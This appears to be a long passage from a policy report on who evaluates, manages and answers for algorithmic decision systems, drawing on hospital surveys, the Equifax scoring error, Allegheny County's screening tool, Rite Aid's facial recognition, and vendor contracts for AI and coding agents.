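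Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in the journal *Health Affairs*. They found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. The 61% is probably not comparable with the 82% for 2024, because it seems to count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. Chang and colleagues give similar 2023 shares for that measure, 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. On that measure, accuracy checks rose by 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 and bias checks by 13, but the share of hospitals doing any evaluation hardly changed. Hospitals already testing some models seem to have extended the tests to more of them, while few others began testing.

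Nong's team found that evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, members of health systems and hospitals that developed their own models, Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals that relied on models from their record-system vendor tested less often. In Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers say this is likely because building and testing a model take similar expertise. The hospitals most likely to evaluate are therefore often judging their own work, while hospitals that buy models are less likely to check them despite having more reason for suspicion.

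*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also used the 2024 survey, but included hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. It found that 47% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did not carry out any of the checks that widely.

A newer wave of the survey shows how quickly the amount of software to evaluate is growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most commonly to write up notes of clinical encounters. Counting only tools built into the record system, the share rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The researchers did not examine whether evaluation had kept pace.

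The hospitals supplied all these answers themselves. The respondent is typically the chief information officer, one of the executives a hospital might name as accountable for evaluation, so some respondents were assessing their own department's work. The survey would also have recorded a one-page check and a year-long study in the same way.

### Several accountable bodies

Respondents to the 2024 survey also selected everyone at their hospital who was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Of these respondents, 66% named a committee or task force set up for such models, 60% named division or department leaders, 56% a clinical decision support committee or similar body, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one of these, a quarter named four, and only 3% named none.

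The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) treats the overlap as a strength, because oversight from several departments helps keep tools in line with a hospital's strategy, safety standards and legal obligations. Chang and colleagues compare the overlap with the "three lines of defense" in financial firms, where front-line staff use a model, risk managers monitor it and internal auditors verify the results. The comparison is generous, because each of the three lines has a different job, whereas respondents ticked only titles and committees, and internal auditors were not among the choices.

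Two hospitals could tick the same four boxes but evaluate their tools very differently. At one, IT staff compare flags with diagnoses every month, department leaders investigate mistakes, a committee checks the results against a threshold, and an executive can switch the tool off. At the other, the committee expects department leaders to report problems, the leaders think IT staff are monitoring the software, the IT staff believe the committee has approved it, and the executive hears of no problems and assumes there are none. The survey answers would not distinguish these hospitals, because respondents did not have to state who leads, how often anyone checks or what follows a bad result. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) adds questions about evaluating generative tools, but respondents still only tick every accountable party that applies.

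It is easier to check whether accountable bodies do any good within a single hospital than across many. A manager can ask each body when it last compared the tool's results with what happened to patients, and what result would make it act. Researchers could compare the number of accountable bodies across hospitals with the share of models evaluated, but this would not settle much, since a rich hospital system may well have more committees and more analysts whether or not the committees help.

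*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, proposes a Chief Health AI Officer, who would vet new models, manage existing ones and monitor their performance continuously. Everyone would know whom to ask about a model. But the officer would have a conflict of interest, because they would be responsible for reporting failures in models they had approved. A hospital could avoid this conflict by keeping one named lead and having someone else do the testing.

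### Who monitors, and who pays

Who should monitor a system is also an open question outside hospitals. Rao and colleagues wrote their study for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The center held three workshops in 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and a mixed group of 157. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers into themes. The study focuses on generative AI, but the researchers consider its ideas relevant to other kinds of AI.

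Rao and colleagues record questions but no answers under the heading "Responsibility – Who Monitors?" Participants asked who should do the monitoring, who should put incidents right and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They also asked how to spare end users the work of confirming that a system behaves properly, and how to sustain outside testing, since third-party evaluations are often one-off events. Because the organisers had asked for open questions, the list does not show how many organisations lack an answer, but it does show that people who work on these systems do not regard the matter as settled.

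Some of the reasons are financial. Workshop participants said that vendors have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that makers and users of AI face too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people. They also saw little reward for reporting incidents. In the worked example, most of the harm from the 98 wrong flags may fall on the people flagged, while the organisation would have to pay to find out about it. Procedure can also delay evaluation, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study.

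Participants also said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that qualified people are hard to hire. Hospitals seem to have modest funds for this work. Advisory Board (2025) describes a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market-research firm, in which the median hospital set aside 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget for AI governance. The median was 6.8% in large health systems and 2.3% in small hospitals. Small hospitals therefore set aside a smaller share of what are probably smaller budgets, although they need much the same skill as large ones to compare a tool's flags with outcomes. In the same survey, 80% said that vendors' claims were difficult to verify without formal governance.

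### Why the evaluator should be someone else

An evaluator chooses which outcomes to count, where to set the threshold and which figure to present first. In the worked example, the tool's builder could truthfully report that overall accuracy had risen from 89% to 90%. The builder need not intend to mislead anyone, since people who believe in their work tend to look first at the figures that support it. Someone with no stake in the tool is more likely to ask how many of the flags were wrong. Participants in the NIST workshops had similar doubts about organisations that monitor their own compliance, given how many compliance failures occur.

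The Epic sepsis model is weaker evidence for independent evaluation than it may seem. Outside validation found a far lower score than the vendor advertised, but a difference in patients could explain the gap even if the vendor had tested the model impartially. Either way, a hospital would have needed a new test on its own patients.

An outside evaluator is more independent but knows less about daily practice, such as that the night shift enters diagnoses late or that one ward uses its own codes. Outsiders may also have less access to data. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A vendor may regard such data as a trade secret, and privacy law may prevent an organisation from giving its activity logs to an outsider. Independent evaluation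 also costs money. Banks, which have long had staff other than the developers validate their models, can spread the cost over many models, but a firm with one system can't.

A small firm can still get part of the benefit with little work. At the recruitment agency, where the computer scientist is due to evaluate her own project, one of the two owners not involved in it could set the threshold before the pilot begins, pick the cases to examine and receive the results directly. This would take the owner a few hours and no programming. The computer scientist would still extract the data, because nobody else can, so the owner would not see any records she left out by mistake. An outside evaluator who came once a year might find those records, but could miss a fall from 47% to 14% for eleven months if it happened just after a visit.

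## Data management: who keeps the inputs right

The computer scientist who will extract the recruitment agency's records for its evaluation also manages them from day to day. This work involves at least seven tasks, which the agency treated as one, and few people have the knowledge and access to do them all. In a larger organisation, the tasks are divided among the department that records the data, the IT staff, the vendor and a privacy officer, who oversees compliance with data-protection law.

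Training data are the past cases from which software derives its rules, and a label is the answer attached to each case, such as "hired". A field is one slot in a record, such as the date a job ended. An upstream change is a change in how data are produced before they reach the system.

| Task | Who could do it | Why nobody may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and labelling training data | Department, vendor | The vendor assumes the department's records are sound. The department assumes that choosing data is part of building software. |
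| Defining fields | Department, IT | Staff think the meaning of an entry is obvious. IT thinks the staff have agreed on it. |
| Watching for upstream changes | IT, vendor, data supplier | The supplier may not know who uses the data. The users expect a warning. |
| Correcting errors about individuals | Department, data supplier | The department expects the supplier to correct its own entry. The supplier never hears of the error. |
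| Controlling access | IT, managers | IT opens accounts when managers ask, and expects them to say when someone no longer needs one. |
| Deleting old records | Privacy officer, IT, department | The officer sets a time limit but cannot use the database. IT waits for the department's approval. |
| Handling data-protection complaints | Privacy officer, department, vendor | The department sends complaints about the software to the vendor, which thinks its only client is the organisation. |

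Most of these assumptions are reasonable, so they persist. IT staff can check that the field for the end date of a candidate's last job contains a valid date, but they cannot know that some recruiters leave it blank when the candidate is still employed and others when they forgot to ask. The recruiters know this, but they do not know that the software treats every blank as "still employed". The two groups would have to talk to each other to find the error, and each thinks its own part is in order.

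European data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. This distinction usually determines which company must answer a complaint, but not which employee should handle it, and the recruitment agency had not decided that either.

### Corrections that do not last

Equifax, one of the three major American credit bureaus, collects data about most adults in the United States and sells it to businesses that decide on loans, jobs and housing. It has to correct errors in that data, and it processes about 765,000 disputes a month from people who think their files are wrong, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

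For most disputes about debts, Equifax asked the company that had supplied the entry whether the entry was right. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the answer without review, even though it sometimes held documents that contradicted the answer. Asking the supplier makes sense because a lender knows its own accounts best, but it also means the supplier is checking its own work. Equifax sent disputes about bankruptcies to a vendor that searched public records. Until February 2023, Equifax generally did not forward the documents people had sent in, and it did not meaningfully audit or test the vendor's data.

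Deleted errors could also come back. Equifax normally hid a deleted entry but kept a trace of it, so that its software could block the entry if a supplier sent it again. Sometimes it erased the entry, which left nothing to check a new submission against. Even with a trace, an entry could return if the debt had been sold and a new collector reported it. Deletion and correction therefore partly conflict. A privacy officer who wants old data gone and a clerk who wants an error to stay corrected need to agree on the minimum record to keep, and somebody has to bring them together.

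### The Equifax scoring error of 2022

In spring 2022 Equifax sold wrong credit scores based on files that were, by its own account, correct. To produce a score, software first turns the file into attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit inquiries in the past month. A scoring model, such as FICO's, then turns the attributes into a number. When Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server on 17 March, it put "test code" into the live system. Some models that relied on dates then used attributes calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one.

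Suppose the fixed date was 1 January and someone applied for four credit cards in March. On 1 April the software should have counted four inquiries in the past month. Instead it would have counted those made in December and found none, so the score would probably have been too high. Someone who had applied for four cards in December and none since would probably have had a score that was too low. Every attribute would still have looked plausible, because zero and four are both common counts of recent inquiries.

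According to the CFPB's order, which uses figures from Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. In August 2022 Equifax had said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of at least 25 points (The Washington Times, 2022). The two 25-point figures are compatible if the August figure included scores that rose. A later class-action settlement covers about 4 million people (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). That number is much larger because the class includes anyone for whom Equifax reported an affected score or attribute, however small the difference (*Class Settlement Agreement and Release*, 2026).

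Most individual changes were small. Equifax told resellers that about 88% of mortgage scores from the affected server had not changed and that fewer than 1% had moved by more than 20 points, an anonymous industry source said in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). But even a small error can change the decision for an applicant near a cut-off. If a lender requires a score of 620, an applicant who should score 625 will be refused if the score is 10 points too low. One big bank reported that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

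Lenders had little chance of noticing the error, because a wrong score looked like any other and the entries in the credit report were correct. A lender that also bought the attributes could in principle have recalculated one from the report, for instance by counting recent inquiries, but it had no reason to. Some companies used the wrong attributes in their own scores, which spread the error to models that Equifax did not run.

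The best official account of the discovery is the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax. It says that Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change, and refers to "unexpected score values" without identifying who noticed them. Equifax fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April. The settlement does not mention any suspension of scoring in the 17 days between the start of the investigation and the final fix.

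Lenders first heard about the error around 20 May, six weeks after the full repair, according to National Mortgage Professional's source. On 1 June Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, said in its notice *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) that about 12% of scores may have been affected. It also reminded lenders that they were responsible for the accuracy of the credit data they submitted to its underwriting software. They had that duty throughout the three weeks of the error, but only Equifax could have found the cause. The rule is still defensible for dealing with the error's effects, since only the lender can reopen its own decision.

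The people refused loans were worse placed than the lenders, because their remedy depended on whether the lender chose to check its decisions. Equifax was not notifying them in May, the same source said. It later advised all consumers to check their credit reports regularly, but the same notice said the error had not affected those reports, so checking one would not have revealed the error. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their terms, and dozens did so, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, which put the number of New Yorkers with lowered scores at about 76,000.

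### What the regulator ordered

In an order issued on 17 January 2025, the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty on Equifax for its handling of disputes as well as the scoring error. Equifax must now review any system change that it can reasonably expect to have a material effect on people's files or reports, and the reviewers must include its internal Change Advisory Board. A programmer who believes a change is harmless will not refer it for review, so the order also requires Equifax to monitor the results of any change to its systems. The order makes the board of directors answerable for compliance but lets the company decide who does the monitoring.

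The monitoring can be simple. After the error, Equifax compared the scores it had sold with scores recalculated using corrected code. If someone had run a sample of files through the old and new code on 17 March, they would have seen many scores change when nobody intended any to. The comparison has to use the live code, because testers may have approved a good version before the test code got into the system.

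Fixing faulty code does not correct the data it has already damaged. In the same month, another coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. The company corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found 10,000 more, some perhaps dating back to January 2020. An engineer could truthfully have reported this fault as fixed in April, so someone else has to be responsible for the files.

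In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action over the scoring error, but it denies liability. The court has given preliminary approval and will hold a final hearing on 22 January 2027.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Lenders had almost nothing to compare a score with, but the call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled some of their screening tool's faulty scores had much more. These workers decide which reports of child maltreatment the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on records about everyone involved, including earlier contact with child welfare services and the courts. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home reaches 18 or more, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

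For a time, some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls tied to open investigations, which left 11,802 referrals. In most of these, the displayed score was right or nearly right.

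Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they chose well. Of the investigated calls in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low and 15% of the others. Workers also sent the riskiest calls for investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

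Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those that should not have been marked. Some of those calls deserved investigation anyway, and the county investigated about 45% of calls overall, so the 57% is not an error rate. But the difference of nine percentage points is modest, and the researchers found no such clear pattern for overestimates outside the highest scores. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, since some reflect information that changed after the call.

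De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the workers' access to the original records and their experience of screening calls before the tool arrived. Workers hired later might do less well, but the study could not test this. An organisation that introduces a score and then closes off the underlying files to save time would lose the benefit of the records immediately and the benefit of that experience as staff leave.

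Even these workers corrected decisions without correcting the data, so the zeros stayed in the system. The tool displayed only the score, so a worker who disagreed with it could not tell whether the cause was a wrong input or an ordinary weakness in the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the problem, but might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop reading the original records.

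A fault like this is easier to find by looking at many cases together. Suppose the records normally show no earlier referrals for 40% of families, and a bad query raises that to 70%. Among 30 calls, about 21 would show zero instead of the expected 12. Chance alone would produce 21 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such batches. An IT employee could run this count every evening without knowing anything about child welfare, but would need someone in the department to say whether families had really changed. A small office with five cases a day would have equally strong evidence after six days. Detecting a fall in the accuracy of its decisions would take far longer, because the office would have to wait for outcomes.

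### How common such problems are

The errors at Equifax and Allegheny County are known because a regulator investigated Equifax and the county let researchers study its mistake. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives a wider picture. It draws on interviews with 53 people who build AI for uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. Twenty-three were based in or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. More than half worked at startups.

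The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes compounding harm later. For example, developers trained models to detect eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and asked specifically about data, so 92% is not the failure rate of AI projects. The interviews are better evidence of how cascades go unnoticed. The harm appears late, and developers have few measures that would reveal it earlier.

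*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) traces many data cascades to incentives, because building a new model earns recognition while looking after data counts as routine work. An organisation can therefore appoint a capable person to manage its data and still find the work undone, because that person's career depends on other work. Responsibility for data is also spread across many roles. Those the paper lists include data collectors, annotators and developers, along with database, legal and licensing teams.

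There is less evidence on whether this has improved. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of data quality under European law, reviews research showing that responsibility is often spread across teams. Governance often falls to informal "compliance champions", who translate between legal requirements and engineering but usually lack resources and formal authority. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites interviews by Qian and others with ten people who worked on datasets at one organisation. The interviewees considered data quality a priority but had no shared definition of it, and often checked it by ad hoc inspection. Neither study counted data cascades, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 92%. Similar gaps seem to persist, but they may have become more or less common.

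*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* also covers newer inputs, including synthetic data and labels that a model assigns. These make ownership harder to settle. A caseworker who enters a record knows what the entry was supposed to mean, but no one in the department knows that about a label that came from a model.

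## Outsourced development and small firms

An organisation that buys a whole system knows little about most of its parts. For example, a letting agency with nine staff might pay a vendor for software that scores people applying to rent flats. The vendor knows which past tenancies the software was trained on and which kinds of applicant it scores badly. The agency knows that half of this spring's applicants are students with no rental history, and its staff meet the people they turn away. Checking whether the scores are fair to students requires both kinds of knowledge. The agency can stop using the software, but only the vendor can change it, and the vendor has no reason to think anything is wrong.

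Outsourced systems often involve more than two companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "algorithmic supply chain" for several organisations that together produce and run a system, linked by the data that pass between them. In one of its examples, a company repackages Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software and sells it to universities. If the software failed to recognise some students, the university could complain to the company, but the company could not retrain Amazon's model.

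Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain. Most companies know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but no more. This makes it hard to assess risk, which requires knowing both how a system works and where people will use it. In many chains nobody knows both, and the researchers conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach to such systems. That seems too pessimistic for a firm with one vendor, since the two companies can exchange what they know if they have agreed to.

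An exchange would still leave some risks hidden. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not know about risks that arose earlier in the supply chain. A supplier may keep them confidential, may not know it has created them, or may have supplied a component that causes trouble only in combination with someone else's. A contract can deal with confidentiality, but the other two problems require testing the finished system on the customer's own cases.

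### Developers who think it is someone else's job

Interviews with developers suggest that many vendors expect the customer to run that test. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies and universities and in open-source projects. Most accepted that their systems could do harm, but thought somebody earlier or later in the supply chain should prevent it.

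Developers' reasons for distancing themselves from responsibility varied with their position in the supply chain. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. Another had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had written it, and he expected whoever used his work next to deal with biased translations, since any engineer in the field would know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defence clients worked with a finished product, but was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

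Each of these positions is understandable. Programmers divide software into modules so that nobody has to understand all of it, and the translation developer could not have tested his work on clients he had never met. But a client with no engineers may not know that translations can be biased, and would reasonably assume that the people who built the software had dealt with such problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies keep few records that would show where a failure began and each can plausibly blame another.

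Widder and Nafus also found developers who did look further. One company cancelled a contract after press reports of what the customer was doing with its software. A team that disliked a project to track garment workers' movements gave it low priority until the client withdrew. Contact with customers helped, but several interviewees expected to lose it as their companies grew. The virtual-reality company had met most of its customers in person, and its technical lead said this "doesn't scale". A small firm may therefore get more attention from a small vendor than from a large one with thousands of clients.

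The researchers found some of their interviewees through existing contacts, and all but one of the 27 identified as men, so the interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. Two papers from 2026 still rely on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* uses them to explain how modular software diffuses responsibility, and *No One to Blame* includes supply chains and outsourcing among 20 themes in explaining why nobody ends up answerable for AI.

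### What the contract has to settle

If each side expects the other to act, the contract is the obvious place to settle who will. The letting agency would need answers to at least five questions.

| Question | If the contract has no answer | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Each side assumes the other has done it. | The vendor supplies its test results, broken down by type of applicant. The agency may try the software on past cases before it commits itself. |
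| Who fixes faults? | The agency waits its turn for support. | The vendor repairs faults that affect decisions by a deadline and identifies the applicants affected. |
| Who hears about changes? | Scores shift overnight and nobody at the agency knows why. | The vendor gives notice of each new version and time to compare it with the old one. |
| Who may see the model and the logs? | The agency cannot work out why someone scored badly. | The agency can export every input, score and version number, and show them to an outside evaluator. |
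| What happens at the end? | The vendor keeps applicants' data and the agency loses its records. | The vendor returns the data, deletes its own copy and hands over the logs. |

American cities have had trouble on most of these points. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. One city was struggling to reach its vendor and found that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Vendors refused to break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, to give cities data about their own staff or residents, or to let them opt out of new AI features. Cities had to sign before they could use paywalled software. Three interviewees regretted the terms they had agreed to once harm appeared.

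Small customers have less chance of changing the terms. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers of AI services offer most customers a standard, non-negotiable contract and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. A customer may have built its business around the service, but the provider would lose little if that customer left.

These contracts also usually include a warranty disclaimer, in which the vendor declines to make any enforceable promise about quality. The disclaimer leaves the customer with the cost of errors and, in practice, with the job of finding out whether the product works, but does not provide the test results, access or expertise needed to do so. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum noticed in the 1990s that software companies claimed every right of ownership over their products while denying responsibility for what the products did. Courts in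 some countries may refuse to enforce these disclaimers.

The letting agency's vendor can't know how carefully staff will type in applicants' incomes, so it would be rash to guarantee the scores. But that does not justify refusing to disclose how the software performed in the vendor's own tests. Some customers ask instead for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses if, for example, someone sues them for discrimination. An indemnity is worth having, but it pays out only after the harm, and only if the person harmed finds out and sues.

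### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It bought the technology from one vendor and later switched to another. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, sued the company and announced a settlement on the same day. The account below follows the FTC's complaint (2023), whose allegations never went to trial.

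Rite Aid kept a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest". Cameras in its stores photographed customers, and software compared the pictures with those in the database. When it found a likely match, it sent both pictures and an instruction to employees' phones. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The software also gave each match a confidence score, and Rite Aid, in consultation with its vendors, set the minimum score for an alert. Employees generally did not see the score, so they could not tell whether a match was near-certain or had barely met the minimum.

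Both vendors had warned Rite Aid not to rely on the matches. In its contract, the first disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for misidentifying anyone. The second stated in its alerts that it had found only a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. The first vendor's disclaimer might have prompted a buyer to test the product, but Rite Aid did not ask that vendor whether anyone had tested it, and did not measure the rate of false matches in its own pilot. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no evidence of accuracy, although by then it knew, or should have known, that the first system had produced many false matches.

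Poor photographs made matters worse. The first vendor had told Rite Aid that good pictures were extremely important, and the company had written standards for lighting, angle and expression. But it also trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many incidents happened at night, when the cameras took their worst pictures, and an employee told the vendor that most of the images enrolled from those cameras were inadequate. One bad picture could cause repeated errors. An executive complained to the vendor that an entry added earlier the same day, with an instruction to contact the police, had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

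Rite Aid's policy was to give employees one to two hours of training before they used the system, but in nearly all cases the company did not check that they had received it. The materials mostly covered how to navigate the app and add new entries, with little or nothing on false matches and nothing on how to compare two faces. The company also told employees to call out the name in the database before asking someone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries did not include a full name.

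The errors were obvious. Between December 2019 and July 2020 the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had entered the person in the database. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a match to the same entry in a distant place that one person could hardly have caused both. One picture that a Bronx store added in May 2020 led to over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the system's total in that period. More than 99% of those alerts came from in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", but the entry stayed active.

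Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl whom the software had misidentified. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores.

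The table sorts the alleged failures by duty. Its last column lists steps Rite Aid could have taken without access to the vendors' models.

| Duty | What the FTC alleges | What Rite Aid could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Employees used the system without verified training, and often acted more aggressively than the alert instructed. | Give access only to people who had completed the training, and teach them to compare faces. |
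| Evaluation | Nobody tested accuracy before, during or after the pilot. Employees left about two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome. | Count bad matches during the pilot, and compare the location of each alert with the store that made the entry. |
| Data management | Employees enrolled blurred and badly lit pictures. The company generally kept pictures indefinitely and left faulty entries active. | Reject pictures that failed its own standards, and suspend an entry after several bad matches. |
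| Security | Many contracts with outside service providers lacked terms on data security, notice of breaches or the return of data. | Use the terms that its own policy already required. |

The security allegations concern Rite Aid's service providers in general, more than 420 of which had received personal information since 2017. The other three rows suggest that outsourcing was only part of the problem. Rite Aid lacked the vendors' knowledge of the software, but it did not need that knowledge to compare two locations. An analyst with a list of alerts could have found the Bronx entry in an afternoon.

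Rite Aid disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, it described a pilot in "a limited number of stores" that it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The FTC refers to hundreds of stores. Its complaint mentions alerts in over 130 stores, which it describes as "a majority" of those with the technology. The total at that time was therefore probably below 300. The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

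The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. If it uses another biometric security system, it must tell people when it enrols them or acts against them because of a match, answer their complaints in writing, and abandon the system if it cannot control the risks. Rite Aid's chief executive must certify compliance every year, the FTC announced. A federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The FTC sued only Rite Aid. The vendor's disclaimer did not protect the company from the regulator, although such a disclaimer may protect a vendor from claims by its customer.

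### Software that arrives without a purchase

Rite Aid could have negotiated the contracts it signed, but organisations also acquire a good deal of AI without any negotiation. Five of the seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues could not develop AI themselves, and all seven used products from vendors. A large purchase normally began with a request for proposals, a public document describing what the city needed. Staff from several departments then scored the vendors' replies, watched demonstrations and negotiated terms. But employees could also buy cheaper products on a city purchasing card, sign up for free ones, accept donations or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. With most of these methods, the city accepted the vendor's terms unchanged.

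Cities set cost thresholds for reviewing purchases because scrutiny takes time and expensive purchases usually carry more risk, but price is a poor guide to the risk of AI tools. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor, which might then have used it to improve its models. An IT director said that his department could see little of what others bought below the threshold. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already used, and employees struggled to turn some of them off. A city that acquires an algorithmic decision system in these ways has not decided to introduce one, so it has had no occasion to decide who will evaluate it.

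The interviewees disagreed about who should check a product's performance, even after a formal purchase. Vendors often provided no evaluations once a product was in use. Four employees said they evaluated products themselves, while seven thought the vendor should do it. One of the four worked for a city that had bought a gunshot detection system. The vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them, so she and her colleagues invented their own measures.

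Johnson and colleagues think governments should do most of this work, because vendors have little incentive to report bad results and city staff know better what residents need. Their argument is persuasive for tests on the city's own streets, but less so for faults in the model itself, which only the vendor can trace. A city could reasonably require the vendor to test each new version, then check the results itself on a sample of local cases.

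### When the terms and the product disagree

Vendors are often customers too, and the same confusion can arise between them and their own suppliers. A vendor may build a client's system with a coding agent, a program that writes and submits software changes with little supervision. The researcher Christoph Treude read the terms for nine AI coding tools and found that their providers gave users rights over the output and left users responsible for its correctness.

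*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares companies' terms with their product documentation. It uses 121 items covering four coding agents and the terms of seven companies, and examines who was supposed to check the agent's work at each stage, from assigning a task to putting the code into use.

The terms for Cursor, one of the four agents, make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. Cursor's documentation describes a feature that evaluates proposed changes itself and approves those below a risk level set by the user. Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction, because on an ordinary reading of the contract users remain responsible for a task they have delegated, even to Cursor's own software. But nobody could later tell from the approval whether the user had evaluated anything. The hosting platform GitHub can log whether a person or an AI agent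 acted, but the log has no field for what the approver examined.

GitHub's own agent cannot approve or merge its own changes. The terms for individual users oblige them to review, test and validate its output. The researchers found no mention of such a duty in the three documents they searched for volume customers, though these customers may still have one under general law. A freelance developer on individual terms may therefore have accepted an explicit duty that a large company has not.

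The study covers only what companies publish, not what developers do. It also shows how hard it is to establish what a vendor has promised. The first version claimed in eight places that something was missing from the documentation, and later readers found that five of those claims were wrong. The researcher made these errors despite having archived every page, so a small firm's owner with only a few hours to check is unlikely to do better.

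### Fewer people than duties

The nine people at the letting agency are busy showing flats and collecting rents, so whoever looks after the software will do so between other tasks. *Design and Evaluation of a Tool to assist Small-Medium Organisations* (Baguley, Hyde and Fischer, 2024) cites official figures showing that small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99.9% of British businesses. It points out that such firms often have no one who can assess the legal requirements, and that money spent on outside advice might do more good elsewhere in the business.

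A small agency probably has nobody who can question the vendor. Even larger organisations find this hard. A privacy specialist in a city of more than 500,000 people told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good. Employees of smaller cities were less likely to know of networks that could help them, and often learned what a product did from the vendor's sales staff. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give wrong answers.

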